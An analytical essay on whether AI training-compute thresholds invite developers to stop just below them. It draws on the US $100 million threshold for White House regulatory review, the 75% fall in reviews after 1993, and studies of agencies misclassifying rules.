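# Do compute thresholds invite AI developers to train just below them? Lessons from the $100 million line in US regulatory review

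## Review thresholds and the two ways of staying under them

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Above the threshold, legal duties such as testing and reporting apply to the model or its developer. Developers choose how long to train, so some might stop just below the threshold and get nearly the same model without those duties.

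The usual precedent for this worry is US regulatory review. In 1993 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12866, which requires US agencies to send their more important draft rules to the White House for review, and to prepare a full cost-benefit study for rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The number of reviews fell by about 75%, mostly because the order deliberately confined review to fewer rules. Critics cite the fall as evidence that agencies misclassified rules to escape review, but that charge needs other evidence, as does the further claim that AI developers would behave in the same way.

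Lawmakers draw such lines because reviewers are few and most cases are minor. US agencies published about 2,300 final rules in 2025, and only 44 of them (roughly 2%) were big enough to need the full study, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026). The wider class of rules that need White House review came to 155 (roughly 7%), according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Numbers of rules and page counts in the Federal Register*. A new administration's first year tends to be quiet, but even in 2024, a very busy year, only 342 rules needed review and only 129 needed the full study.

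The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which conducts the reviews, had the equivalent of 55 full-time staff in fiscal year 2023, down from 90 in 1981 (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)*). The same staff also approve the forms and surveys that agencies send to the public, and more than 1,000 of these can be waiting at once. An office of that size could not read every federal rule carefully.

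### How the White House reviews a rule

Congress created OIRA, which is part of the president's budget office, in 1980 to cut federal paperwork. A year later, an order from President Ronald Reagan gave it the job of reviewing regulations. Clinton's order replaced Reagan's and is still in force, with amendments. An agency generally may not publish a rule under review until OIRA finishes or runs out of time, and the limit is normally 90 days.

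During those days an OIRA desk officer reads the draft, consults the budget staff and sometimes other departments, and negotiates with the agency. Outright refusals are rare. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011) reports that in 2010, 79% of the rules under review were changed at least somewhat and 14% were unchanged, while agencies withdrew about 6% and OIRA sent back none. The changes can be slight. Congress's auditors looked at 85 rules in 2003 and found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third, most often by suggesting new wording for the explanatory preamble. Still, review takes time and the agency loses some control over its own rule, which is reason enough to want to avoid it.

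Section 3(f) of the order sets out four tests. A rule is a significant rule, and must go to OIRA, if it is likely to do any of the following:

1. affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to the economy as a whole or one sector of it, to jobs, productivity or competition, to people's health and safety or the environment, or to communities and governments at the state, local or tribal level;
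2. seriously conflict with what another agency is doing or planning;
3. materially change the budgetary effect of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programs, or the rights and obligations of the people who receive them;
4. raise novel legal or policy issues.

For any significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits. A rule that meets the first test is economically significant, and the agency must also supply a regulatory impact analysis. In that analysis, the agency quantifies, as far as feasible, the costs and benefits of the rule and of reasonable alternatives, including non-regulatory ones, and explains why it prefers its own plan.

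The threshold stayed at $100 million from 1993 until President Joe Biden raised it to $200 million in 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked that change on January 20, 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Significant rule*). OIRA's public list of pending rules, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), used the $100 million definition in July 2026.

The agency, which has a reason to want a low classification, is the first to judge which side of the line a rule falls on. It sends OIRA a list of planned rules and marks the ones it believes are significant. OIRA, a small office, then has ten working days to overrule it. If OIRA doesn't object to an unmarked rule in that time, the rule escapes review unless the plan for it changes materially.

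A rule with an estimated effect below $100 million can still be reviewed, though people who cite the precedent tend to treat that line as the boundary of review. If a rule with an estimated effect of $95 million raises a novel legal issue or conflicts with another agency's plans, OIRA reviews it. Such a rule may even be economically significant, under the half of the first test that concerns material harm. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) counts 449 OIRA reviews in 2025, including reviews of proposed rules, and only 98 of them concerned economically significant rules. More than three quarters of the reviews therefore dealt with rules that agencies and OIRA had judged not to meet the first test. A low estimate mostly spares an agency the regulatory impact analysis. To avoid review altogether, the agency has to treat the rule as meeting none of the four tests.

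### Training compute

AI laws use a different quantity, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means showing the model a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. FLOP is a count, but people often confuse it with a speed because chip makers advertise speeds in FLOP per second.

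In a worked example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 5,300 such chips for ten weeks, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need ten times as many. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips fall short of their rated speed.

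Those two amounts are the usual thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure into US policy in 2023. That order has been revoked, but California has since put the same number into state law.

Compute thresholds count operations, although the concern is with what a model can do, because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts test data. More compute brings lower loss, and lower loss has tended to bring better performance on tasks people care about. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people are likely to rely on it, so more is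 at stake when it fails.

None of these links is tight. Performance on some tasks has worsened with scale, at least over some range, and on others it has seemed to improve in sudden jumps. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds but call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Their case for using it anyway is practical. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model yet to test. The calculation takes little effort, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost. On their 2024 figures, the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and for one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, so a threshold at that level exempts universities and most small companies.

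They therefore want the threshold to work as an "initial filter". A developer that crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, taking a few precautions in the meantime. The test results should then determine which costlier safeguards are necessary. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose, whether or not those risks turn out to be serious.

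### Notches and bunching

Economists call a line of this sort a notch, meaning that crossing it by a small amount brings a large jump in duties or costs. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas Notches*, gives the example of Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes. A worker whose earnings go slightly over the limit loses eligibility altogether. Under a graduated income tax, the higher rate applies only to the income above the bracket's edge. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, calls that a kink, because it changes the slope of a person's options rather than their level.

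The $100 million line and the compute thresholds are both notches. A rule with an effect of $101 million needs an analysis of the whole rule, not just the last million dollars. Likewise, a developer that trains a model with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP is subject to every duty that applies at 10^26.

If people respond to a notch, there should be bunching, meaning more cases just below the threshold than would be expected without it. Suppose that about ten rules a year fell into each $5 million band near the line, except that eighteen fell between $95 million and $100 million and only two between $100 million and $105 million. The eight extra rules just below the line would be bunching. They would be good evidence that agencies were responding to the line, but they would not show what the agencies had done to the rules or to the estimates, which is what anyone drafting a law most needs to know.

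### Misclassification and real avoidance

Misclassification means reporting something as below a threshold when a correct measurement would put it above. For example, an agency misclassifies a rule if it estimates the annual effect at $95 million when the correct figure is $110 million. The low estimate changes neither the rule nor its effect on the economy. An analyst might shade the estimate on purpose or simply overlook a category of costs, and because the estimate is a forecast, outsiders may find it hard to tell which happened.

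Now take a developer that had planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and ends it at 9.5 × 10^25. Here the report is accurate, and the model really is below the 10^26 line. This is real avoidance: changing the thing itself so that it truly falls below. The developer has obeyed the law, and an auditor with access to every log would find nothing wrong. (A developer that stopped at the same point because its money ran out has not avoided anything, although from outside the two runs look identical.)

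In principle, agencies and developers could each stay under a threshold either by making real cuts or by underreporting. An agency could drop a costly requirement to bring its rule's actual cost down to $95 million, and a developer could leave part of a training run out of its count. Misreporting by developers is plausible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of the technical options, found that none of the existing regimes it covers has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

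US agencies are accused mainly of misclassifying rules by shading their estimates, whereas the worry about developers is mainly that they will actually do smaller training runs to stay under the threshold. Proof that agencies shade their estimates would therefore not show that developers cut their runs short. Audits and penalties can deter false reports, but they don't stop a developer from doing a smaller run and reporting it truthfully. If that is a problem, regulators will have to change the threshold or use a different trigger.

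Whether training just below a threshold is a problem depends on how risky the smaller model is. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says a training threshold works only if the models that developers can train below it do not become dangerous. Heim and Koessler are fairly unconcerned about this. They argue that, with the same algorithms, less compute means a less capable and therefore less risky model, which makes the threshold hard to game. A benchmark score is easier to game, since a developer might lower it without giving up much real ability.

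That argument is right, but it offers little reassurance about runs that stop just short of the threshold. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^25 reduces compute by about 14%. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so the cut amounts to between five and six weeks of growth, and the smaller model would probably be almost as capable. However, lawmakers who chose 10^26 had already accepted that a model at 9.5 × 10^25 would go without scrutiny. If such a model is dangerous, they set the threshold too high, whether or not any developer tries to avoid it.

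The effect of a deeper cut is harder to judge. A developer that had planned to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP but stops just below 10^26 gives up about two thirds of its compute, which should make its model noticeably less capable. It may be able to recover much of that capability by improving the model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The developer would presumably have made the same improvements to the larger model, so the smaller one would still be less capable. But the improvements can raise the smaller model to a level of capability that lawmakers had expected only above the threshold.

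*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, reports four such routes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers its users. Inference computation does not count toward the thresholds, because every threshold regime the paper surveys measures training and none attaches a duty to inference.

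## Why White House reviews of new rules fell by 75 per cent after 1993

OIRA reviewed an average of 2,382 draft rules a year between February 1981 and September 1993, under President Reagan's Executive Order 12291. From October 1993 to September 2017, under Clinton's Executive Order 12866, it reviewed an average of 596 a year, which is 75% lower.

The yearly counts also show a 75% fall, from an average of 2,342 reviews a year in 1981–1992 to 594 in 1994–2016. These averages leave out 1993, when one order replaced the other. The counts for 1981 to 1991 come from the budget office's *Executive Order No. 12291 Annual Report for 1991*, and Crews compiled those for 1991 to 2025 from OIRA's public database. Both sources give 2,523 reviews for 1991.

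These are counts of reviews, not rules, and OIRA often reviews the same rule twice, as a proposal and again in final form. The totals after 1993 also include about 68 notices and early-stage documents a year, which the older tables don't list separately. Without them, the fall would be nearer 78%.

### What each order sent to OIRA

The $100 million line is older than both orders, so it did not cause the fall. Presidents had been asking agencies to justify their bigger rules since the early 1970s, and in 1978 President Jimmy Carter's Executive Order 12044 required agencies to analyze at least every rule with a $100 million effect on the economy. The White House groups that read those analyses could only advise, and they filed their comments during the public comment period, after the agency had published its proposal.

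Reagan kept the amount as part of the definition of a "major rule". A rule was major if it was likely to have an annual effect of $100 million or more, raise costs or prices sharply, or significantly harm such things as competition, employment or innovation. Agencies had to write a regulatory impact analysis for each major rule. They also had to show, as far as the law allowed, that the benefits of any new rule outweighed its costs.

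Review was a separate requirement that applied to rules of any size. Reagan's order required agencies to send OIRA every proposed and final rule before publication. Agencies had to submit a major rule 60 days before publishing the proposal and 30 days before publishing the final version, and any other rule 10 days before publishing either. The order did not cover independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, and the budget office could exempt whole classes of rules. For all other rules, the $100 million line affected only how much analysis the agency did and how early it had to send the draft.

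Most of the rules OIRA received were therefore small. GAO's *Regulatory Review* (1989), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, counted 1,044 reviews from January to May 1989, of which 1,005 (96%) concerned non-major rules. The share for all of 1991 was similar, at 94%. The Commerce Department sent 208 rules that year and the Education Department 124, none of them major. OIRA had 40 professional staff in 1989 and estimated that at least three quarters of its effort went into its duties under the paperwork law. It had passed 77% of the drafts since 1981 without change.

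Clinton's order of September 30, 1993 kept the $100 million line for analysis but ended the routine submission of other rules to OIRA. OIRA would now review a rule only if it or the agency identified the rule as significant. A rule with a $5 million effect might not conflict with another agency's plans, affect benefit programs or raise a new legal question. Under Reagan, the agency had to send such a rule to OIRA ten days before publication, but under Clinton it could publish the rule without OIRA review.

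The Congressional Research Service attributes the fall to OIRA's focus on significant rules, which cut its reviews from between 2,000 and 3,000 a year to between 500 and about 700. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) gives the same explanation. Neither report tests this explanation against alternatives, but the timing fits. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Executive Order No. 12866, Regulatory Planning and Review* (1994), OIRA reviewed 578 rules in the order's first six months, about half the earlier rate. The number would have been lower still, but some agencies were slow to set up a system for sorting their rules and kept sending in ones that no longer needed review. They would probably not have done so if they had been trying to avoid OIRA. The yearly total then fell to 831 in 1994, 620 in 1995 and 507 in 1996.

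Nor were agencies issuing fewer rules. They published 4,155 final rules in 1992, 4,867 in 1994 and 4,937 in 1996, on Crews's figures.

OIRA seems to have used the time it gained to review rules more closely, though not immediately. The average review took 29 days in 1991, 31 in 1994 and 78 in 2025. In 1994 agencies changed 37% of the rules under review before publishing them, and by 2010 that share had risen to 79%.

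### Whether the largest rules disappeared from review

Widespread misclassification could also have reduced the total. Reviews of the largest rules can distinguish between the two explanations. Both orders required OIRA to review these rules, so the change in scope should have reduced only reviews of smaller rules. If agencies had been misclassifying $100 million rules as minor, reviews of the largest rules should have fallen too.

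The Congressional Research Service considers Clinton's "economically significant" rules essentially the same as Reagan's "major" rules, so the two can be compared. The table gives the yearly counts for the 13 years up to the change and the 13 years after it. Each order applied for part of 1993.

| Year | All reviews | Major rules | Year | All reviews | Economically significant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
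| 1981 | 2,800 | 60 | 1994 | 831 | 134 |
| 1982 | 2,639 | 79 | 1995 | 620 | 74 |
| 1983 | 2,485 | 63 | 1996 | 507 | 74 |
| 1984 | 2,115 | 60 | 1997 | 505 | 81 |
| 1985 | 2,215 | 60 | 1998 | 487 | 73 |
| 1986 | 2,007 | 73 | 1999 | 587 | 86 |
| 1987 | 2,316 | 70 | 2000 | 582 | 92 |
| 1988 | 2,363 | 83 | 2001 | 700 | 111 |
| 1989 | 2,220 | 79 | 2002 | 669 | 100 |
| 1990 | 2,139 | 82 | 2003 | 715 | 101 |
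| 1991 | 2,523 | 142 | 2004 | 626 | 85 |
| 1992 | 2,285 | 121 | 2005 | 611 | 82 |
| 1993 | 2,167 | 106 | 2006 | 600 | 71 |

The fall was entirely in OIRA's reviews of smaller rules, which dropped by 78%, from an average of 2,258 a year in 1981 to 1992 to 492 a year in 1994 to 2016. Over the same periods, its reviews of larger rules rose by about a quarter, from an average of 81 major rules a year to 102 economically significant ones.

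Reviews of large rules fell after 1993, but this looks like a return to their usual level. OIRA reviewed an average of 71 large rules a year in the 1980s and 1990. Reviews then jumped by 73% in 1991 alone and averaged 123 a year from 1991 to 1993, before falling to about 76 a year from 1995 to 1998. A series that starts in 1991, as Crews's table does, leaves out the earlier years and shows only a drop of nearly 40%, which is what misclassification would produce.

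Misclassification may explain part of the drop in reviews of large rules, but it can't explain much of the 75% fall in total reviews. Between 1991–1993 and 1995–1998, total reviews fell by about 1,795 a year, while reviews of large rules fell by about 48 a year. Even if all 48 were large rules falsely labelled as smaller ones, they would account for less than 3% of the total fall.

Inflation pushes more rules over a fixed dollar line every year, so the number of large rules could have grown even while agencies were lowering some of their estimates to stay under $100 million. This makes the later growth weaker evidence that agencies reported their estimates accurately.

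### How OIRA overrules an agency's label

A count of economically significant rules also wouldn't show whether agencies misclassify smaller ones. Suppose a rule with a $20 million effect raises a novel legal issue and the agency calls it non-significant. OIRA doesn't review the rule, though it should, and the number of economically significant rules stays the same. Review counts from before 1993 can't serve as a baseline either, because OIRA then received such rules however the agency classified them.

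Two officials could read the same draft rule and honestly disagree about whether it meets the tests in section 3(f). Only the first of the four tests contains a number, and it also has a second half about material harm. The others depend on whether a conflict with another agency is "serious", whether a change to a benefit program is "material", and whether an issue is "novel".

For that reason, both orders let the agency classify a rule first but gave the White House the final decision. Reagan's order allowed the budget director to classify any rule as major and to treat a set of related rules as a single major rule, so an agency could not be sure of avoiding the analysis by splitting a $150 million rule into two $75 million ones.

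The power is harder to use under Clinton's order. Under Reagan, a false label spared the agency only the regulatory impact analysis, and OIRA still received the draft and could spot the error. Since 1993, OIRA has had to decide from the agency's list of planned rules, often before seeing any text, and a low label can now spare the agency the review as well. Narrowing the scope of review caused the 75% fall and also gave agencies a new reason to misclassify rules, so people who cite the fall as a result of misclassification may have the order of events backwards.

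The Office of Management and Budget's 1994 report shows how the new system began. In the first six months agencies sent lists covering 1,624 planned rules:

- Agencies marked 1,047 as non-significant (64%), and OIRA agreed.
- Agencies marked 316 as significant (19%), and OIRA agreed.
- OIRA designated the other 261 as significant (16%) over the agency's initial view.

On the first of those figures, OIRA itself thought that nearly two thirds of the listed rules could do without review. That is strong support for the narrower scope as the main cause, since OIRA had every reason to object if agencies were hiding rules from it. (The lists did not cover every federal rule, so the 64% doesn't translate directly into a fall in reviews.)

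Agencies initially marked only 316 of the 577 rules that ended up as significant, and OIRA added the other 45%. The report acknowledges that rule writers "might prefer not to have another review layer", and that reviewers might prefer to see too many rules rather than too few. But it also says that some agencies hadn't known how much information OIRA needed, and that disagreements became less common with experience.

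I would be wrong to read the 45% as a rate of evasion.

This figure comes from the first months of a new definition and includes only the labels that OIRA corrected. Later researchers have looked for mislabelled rules that OIRA missed, and the case for misclassification depends on their work, not on the 75% drop.

### Changes to the line since 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14094 doubled the line to $200 million in April 2023. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* describes this as an effort to limit the number of rules needing review. The order also replaced the label "economically significant" with "Section 3(f)(1) significant". A separate law, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, kept defining major rules by a $100 million effect, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules*. Trump's Executive Order 14148 restored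 the $100 million line in January 2025.

Doubling the threshold from $100 million to $200 million had no visible effect on the number of reviews. OIRA completed 161 reviews of rules in the top category in 2022, the last full year under the old threshold, and 172 in 2024, under the new one. Reviews of all kinds rose from 485 to 554. The political calendar probably mattered more than the threshold. The administration was working through its rules in an election year, and 45 of the 172 reviews came in April 2024 alone.

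The new label did make the counts easy to misread. Crews's table shows economically significant reviews falling from 161 in 2022 to 60 in 2023 and zero in 2024 because OIRA had stopped using the term, not because agencies had learned to keep every rule below the line. A note under the table gives the 172 reviews under the new label. Ballotpedia's total of 114 for 2023 similarly omits 48 reviews from January to March under the old label. Counts of AI models could be misread in the same way. If lawmakers raise a compute threshold, the number of covered models can drop at once without any developer changing its plans.

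In February 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended review to the independent regulatory agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Reagan and Clinton had both left these agencies out. That May, OIRA finished reviewing a Federal Communications Commission proposal on the bodies that certify radio devices, its first review of a rule from that commission since 1982.

The wider scope should eventually raise the number of reviews, but it did not in its first year. There were 449 reviews in 2025, about a hundred fewer than the year before. Even that total overstates how much reviewing took place, because agencies withdrew 71 of the 100 rules counted in January. OIRA completed only three reviews in February. In January 2026 it completed 52, of which 18 were economically significant, and 98 were pending on February 2.

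From 2017 to 2025 OIRA averaged 478 reviews a year, about 80% below the 1981–1992 average and so slightly more than the 75% fall. Although the threshold was $200 million for part of this period, reviews in the top category averaged 138 a year, compared with 81 under Reagan's order.

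## How often agencies misclassify rules to avoid review

Agencies have a reason to label their rules as less significant than they are, and at least one senior OIRA official thought they did it on purpose. How often they do it is much less clear. John Graham ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006. In *Stealth Regulation*, he and Broughel argue that too many important decisions escape review, but even they call the extent of agency evasion an open question.

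Much of what legal scholars call "avoidance" isn't misclassification. For instance, an agency that publishes advice instead of a binding rule has changed what it does, not just what it reports.

### How agencies stay out of review

The simplest tactic is to give a low cost estimate. *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a student Note in the Harvard Law Review, relays an account of it from Donald Arbuckle, who spent much of his career at OIRA and was its acting head under both Clinton and George W. Bush. He thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was particularly good at it, sometimes supplying a low figure and sometimes using methods that took the lower end of the range of possible costs. If engineers think a rule could cost anywhere from $80 million to $130 million a year, an agency that reports $80 million hasn't made anything up, and OIRA would struggle to prove the figure wrong. The Note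 doesn't identify a rule that EPA kept below the $100 million line in this way.

Arbuckle has written that under Reagan's order agencies also sometimes split a major rule into two or more smaller ones. EPA first set out to regulate greenhouse gases in a single rulemaking, but after a change of administration it issued four rules: a finding that carbon dioxide endangers the public, limits on car emissions, and two rules on permits for stationary sources such as power plants. *Regulatory Bundling* (Nou and Stiglitz 2019) uses the case to show how much choice an agency has over the scope of a rule, but the case doesn't show that EPA was hiding the cost. When an agency splits a rule into two $75 million rules, both estimates may be accurate, and labeling each rule as below the $100 million line is wrong only if the reviewer is supposed to add them together.

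A third option is to say that nobody can estimate a rule's cost. In 1988 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was finishing a rule that required federally funded family-planning programs to be separate from facilities that provided abortions. Commenters on the draft said that separation would be expensive enough to require a regulatory impact analysis. According to *OIRA Avoidance*, HHS didn't dispute this, but it didn't write the analysis. Instead, it replaced the fixed requirement with a case-by-case test that weighed several factors, then argued that the costs had become too speculative to count.

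The case is less damning than it first looks. HHS presumably escaped only the analysis, not White House review as the Note has it, because Reagan's order sent every rule to OIRA whatever its cost. The administration also favored the rule, so the White House may have been happy to see it go through quickly. And HHS did change the rule, adopting a flexible test that made costs harder to predict. This was therefore partly real avoidance and partly a convenient reading of the uncertainty HHS had created.

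The tactic scholars discuss most is issuing guidance documents, which tell companies how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its powers. They aren't legally binding, but companies often follow them. In 1994, in response to deaths in a drug trial, the Food and Drug Administration proposed new reporting requirements for drug makers. After heavy criticism it withdrew part of the proposal in 1997 and said it would write guidance instead.

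Issuing guidance instead of a rule doesn't always avoid OIRA review. In 2011 HHS used a guidance document to define "essential health benefits" under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Mendelson and Wiener (2014), in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA*, report that HHS announced its plans, took public comments and showed the document to OIRA, which cleared it. Critics still complained, because a rule of that size would have needed a full cost-benefit analysis and the guidance did not.

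In 2007, President George W. Bush formally required agencies to submit significant guidance documents to OIRA. President Barack Obama revoked that order in 2009, though his budget director told agencies that OIRA would continue to review such documents. OIRA seems to review few of them. Its records list eight documents with "guidance" in the title for 2010 and no more than four for any other year from 1998 to early 2013, though other reviews may have gone unrecorded.

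Finally, an agency can call a rule non-significant and hope that OIRA doesn't object within its ten days. *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (Nou 2013) describes a 2011 Department of Agriculture rule that required the department's contractors to certify that they, their subcontractors and their suppliers were obeying all applicable labor laws. A contractor that certified wrongly could be liable for making a false claim to the government. The department labelled the rule "not significant", and OIRA didn't review it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the rule raised novel legal issues and suggested that the department had been disingenuous.

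Nou thinks it at least plausible that the rule was significant, but doesn't say that the department acted in bad faith. Bad faith would be hard to show, because an auditor can't settle whether a legal issue is novel by redoing a calculation, as they could with a cost estimate.

### Why an agency would accept a weaker tool

Nou, who had worked at OIRA, offers a general account of this behavior, which she calls self-insulation. A rule can take years of work by lawyers, scientists and economists, so an agency loses a lot if the White House sends it back or insists on changes. But the White House has limited staff and can't contest every decision. An agency can therefore protect a decision by making it more work to review, even if that means using a less effective tool.

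Her main example is EPA's regulation of the structures that draw cooling water into power plants, which can kill fish. EPA could set conditions in each plant's permit, which OIRA doesn't review, but this would change policy only one plant at a time. Guidance would cover every plant at once and probably attract less scrutiny than a rule, but plants could ignore it. A binding rule would have the most effect, but EPA would probably have to supply a cost-benefit analysis, and a president who wanted less regulation could cite the costs in that analysis to justify blocking the rule.

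In Nou's account, a non-significant label is attractive because it lets an agency issue a legally binding rule with a fair chance of avoiding review. If that fails, the agency can send OIRA a vague analysis, submit the draft just before a legal deadline, or recruit other departments as allies. Nou offers a testable prediction that agencies will do more of this when they disagree more with the president. She explains why agencies might insulate themselves and gives examples, but doesn't estimate how many do.

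### The Harvard count of corrected labels

*OIRA Avoidance* tried to count misclassified rules. It examined rules from EPA, the Interior Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that OIRA had reviewed between 2000 and late 2010. It checked each rule's first entry in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules, where agencies say whether they expect a rule to be economically significant. It counted a rule as a possible case of avoidance if that entry didn't label it economically significant but OIRA later concluded that it was.

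| Agency | OIRA reviews | Separate rules | First label too low, later corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 133 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| NOAA | 15 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Interior | 50 | 22 | 4 | 18% |

Together that makes 23 of 110 rules, or about a fifth. The EPA figure leaves out ten more rules that the agency had labelled too low, because OIRA would have reviewed them anyway under one of the order's other tests. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how rules escape review, but they belong in a count of misclassification at the $100 million line, because an agency that labels a rule too low also avoids the regulatory impact analysis. With those ten included, EPA initially labelled 26 of 78 rules too low, or a third.

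Two patterns made the author suspect that agencies mislabeled some rules on purpose to avoid review. In 2001, when Bush replaced Clinton, OIRA raised the labels of 5 of the 11 EPA rules it reviewed, perhaps because holdover Clinton officials were resisting the new administration. At Interior, the four rules whose labels changed concerned oil and gas royalties, oil shale, offshore renewable energy and abandoned mines. All were more likely to cause a political fight than the yearly rules on hunting migratory birds, which kept their original labels.

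Neither pattern is strong evidence of avoidance. Nou cites an average of 844 days between a rule's first listing and its completion under Clinton, so many of the EPA rules that OIRA reviewed in 2001 may have received their first label before anyone knew who the next president would be. The bird-hunting rules repeat every year, so Interior could learn what they cost, but it had much less experience with offshore wind. The comparison between agencies is weak evidence too. NOAA, which the Note chose partly because its work is uncontroversial, had the highest share, but it had only ten rules, so a single case changes its share by ten percentage points.

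The larger problem is that honest agencies would produce many of the same corrections. Agencies list rules in the Unified Agenda long before they finish them, sometimes before they know whether they will go ahead at all. Costs can then rise as engineers do more work, and the rule itself can change during review. Mendelson and Wiener argue that the first listing is weak evidence of an agency's intent, and that the label to check is the one it gave when it sent the draft to OIRA. The author also counted labels as "too low" when the agency had marked a rule's significance as undetermined.

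Of the 78 EPA labels, 16 were corrected upward and 5 downward. That imbalance could come entirely from the way the author chose the sample, even though one might expect honest revisions to raise about as many labels as they lower. A footnote shows that the EPA sample was drawn from OIRA's list of *economically significant* reviews. Suppose that out of 100 honest first labels, ten turn out too low and ten too high. A list of rules that ended up above $100 million will include all ten that moved up and few or none of those that moved down.

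The count also misses successful avoidance, which matters most, because it treats a rule as suspicious only if OIRA corrected the label. The Note says that avoidance may therefore be more common than its figures suggest. It may also be less common, since the figures include honest errors. The one-fifth share therefore can't be used as the rate of deliberate misclassification, or as a minimum or maximum for it.

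### Two OIRA officials disagree

The Note also reports interviews with Arbuckle and with Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA from 1993 to 1998. They agreed that agencies have an incentive to avoid review, and Arbuckle thought agencies acted on it. Regulatory impact analyses were expensive and often of little use to the agencies that wrote them, review took a long time, and in the early years some rules "disappeared" at the White House. But he recalled that agencies were careful not to go too far, because they wanted OIRA to trust how they labeled their other rules.

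Katzen attributed most low classifications to mistakes. Agencies miscalculated or failed to submit a rule when they should have. In her experience, agencies argued with OIRA mainly about whether a rule was significant under the order's other tests, and they mostly lost. They rarely argued about the $100 million line.

She also remembered that before Clinton's order took effect in 1993, OIRA staff checked how many outstanding rules were close to $100 million and found very few. Most had estimates far below the line, and the rest were in the hundreds of millions. If agencies had been trimming estimates just enough to avoid the analysis, there should have been a cluster of rules between $90 million and $100 million. Her account is evidence against bunching at the time, but she was recalling the check 17 years later and gave no figures. Staff would also have seen no cluster if agencies had cut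 estimates further, for example from $120 million to $40 million.

The best-known dispute from this period concerns safety labels on meat and poultry. Katzen learned from the Washington Post that the Department of Agriculture was planning to require them, at a cost obviously far above $100 million. OIRA told the department to withdraw the rule or submit it for review, and the department submitted it. The newspaper story ran on May 6, 1993, nearly five months before Clinton signed his order, though writers often cite the dispute as avoidance under that order. Reagan's order still applied, and it required the department to send OIRA the draft even if the labels cost nothing. The department had initially failed to submit the rule, but there is no sign that anyone lowered a cost estimate to avoid review. The dispute also shows how hard it is to hide a large rule that affects every supermarket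 in the country.

The two officials may have seen different things. Much of Arbuckle's experience came from the Reagan years, when a low estimate was enough to avoid the extra work. Katzen was a political appointee who helped run the new system, and she had some reason to think it worked. Even she conceded that Congress had since made a low estimate more attractive. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a major rule can't take effect for 60 days after the agency sends it to Congress, twice the usual wait.

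### Whether heavier review changes what agencies write

Acs and Cameron (2013) tested this more systematically in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance"*. They reasoned that if agencies split or disguise large rules to avoid OIRA, the agencies that OIRA watches most closely should do it most, and should therefore start fewer economically significant rules and more rules of other kinds.

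The researchers counted the new rules that 25 agencies listed in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2010, in two-year periods matching the terms of Congress. For each agency they also calculated an audit rate, the share of its more important rules that OIRA reviewed at least once. OIRA's influence is hard to separate from that of the agencies' own leaders, because a president controls OIRA and also appoints those leaders. If EPA writes fewer rules under a Republican president, OIRA may have discouraged it, or EPA's new leaders may want fewer rules.

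To separate the two, Acs and Cameron included seven independent commissions. Presidents appoint the commissioners, but OIRA didn't review the commissions' rules in those years. They first predicted each agency's audit rate from whether it was exempt, which party was in power, and other factors. They then tested whether a higher predicted rate went with more or fewer rules. This works only if, after accounting for the other factors, the exemption has no effect on how many rules an agency writes except through OIRA's reviews.

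Their main estimates were:

- for economically significant rules, a coefficient of −1.83 with a standard error of 2.05;
- for other rules, a coefficient of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.43.

The estimates show fewer large rules and more small ones where OIRA reviews more, as avoidance would produce. But the estimate for large rules is so imprecise that it is compatible with a big fall, no change or a rise. Agencies started an average of only about two such rules in each two-year period, so there is little data. The increase in other rules just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. Leaving out either rules with legal deadlines (0.48, standard error 0.47) or the agencies that write the most rules (0.44, standard error 0.37) makes it statistically insignificant.

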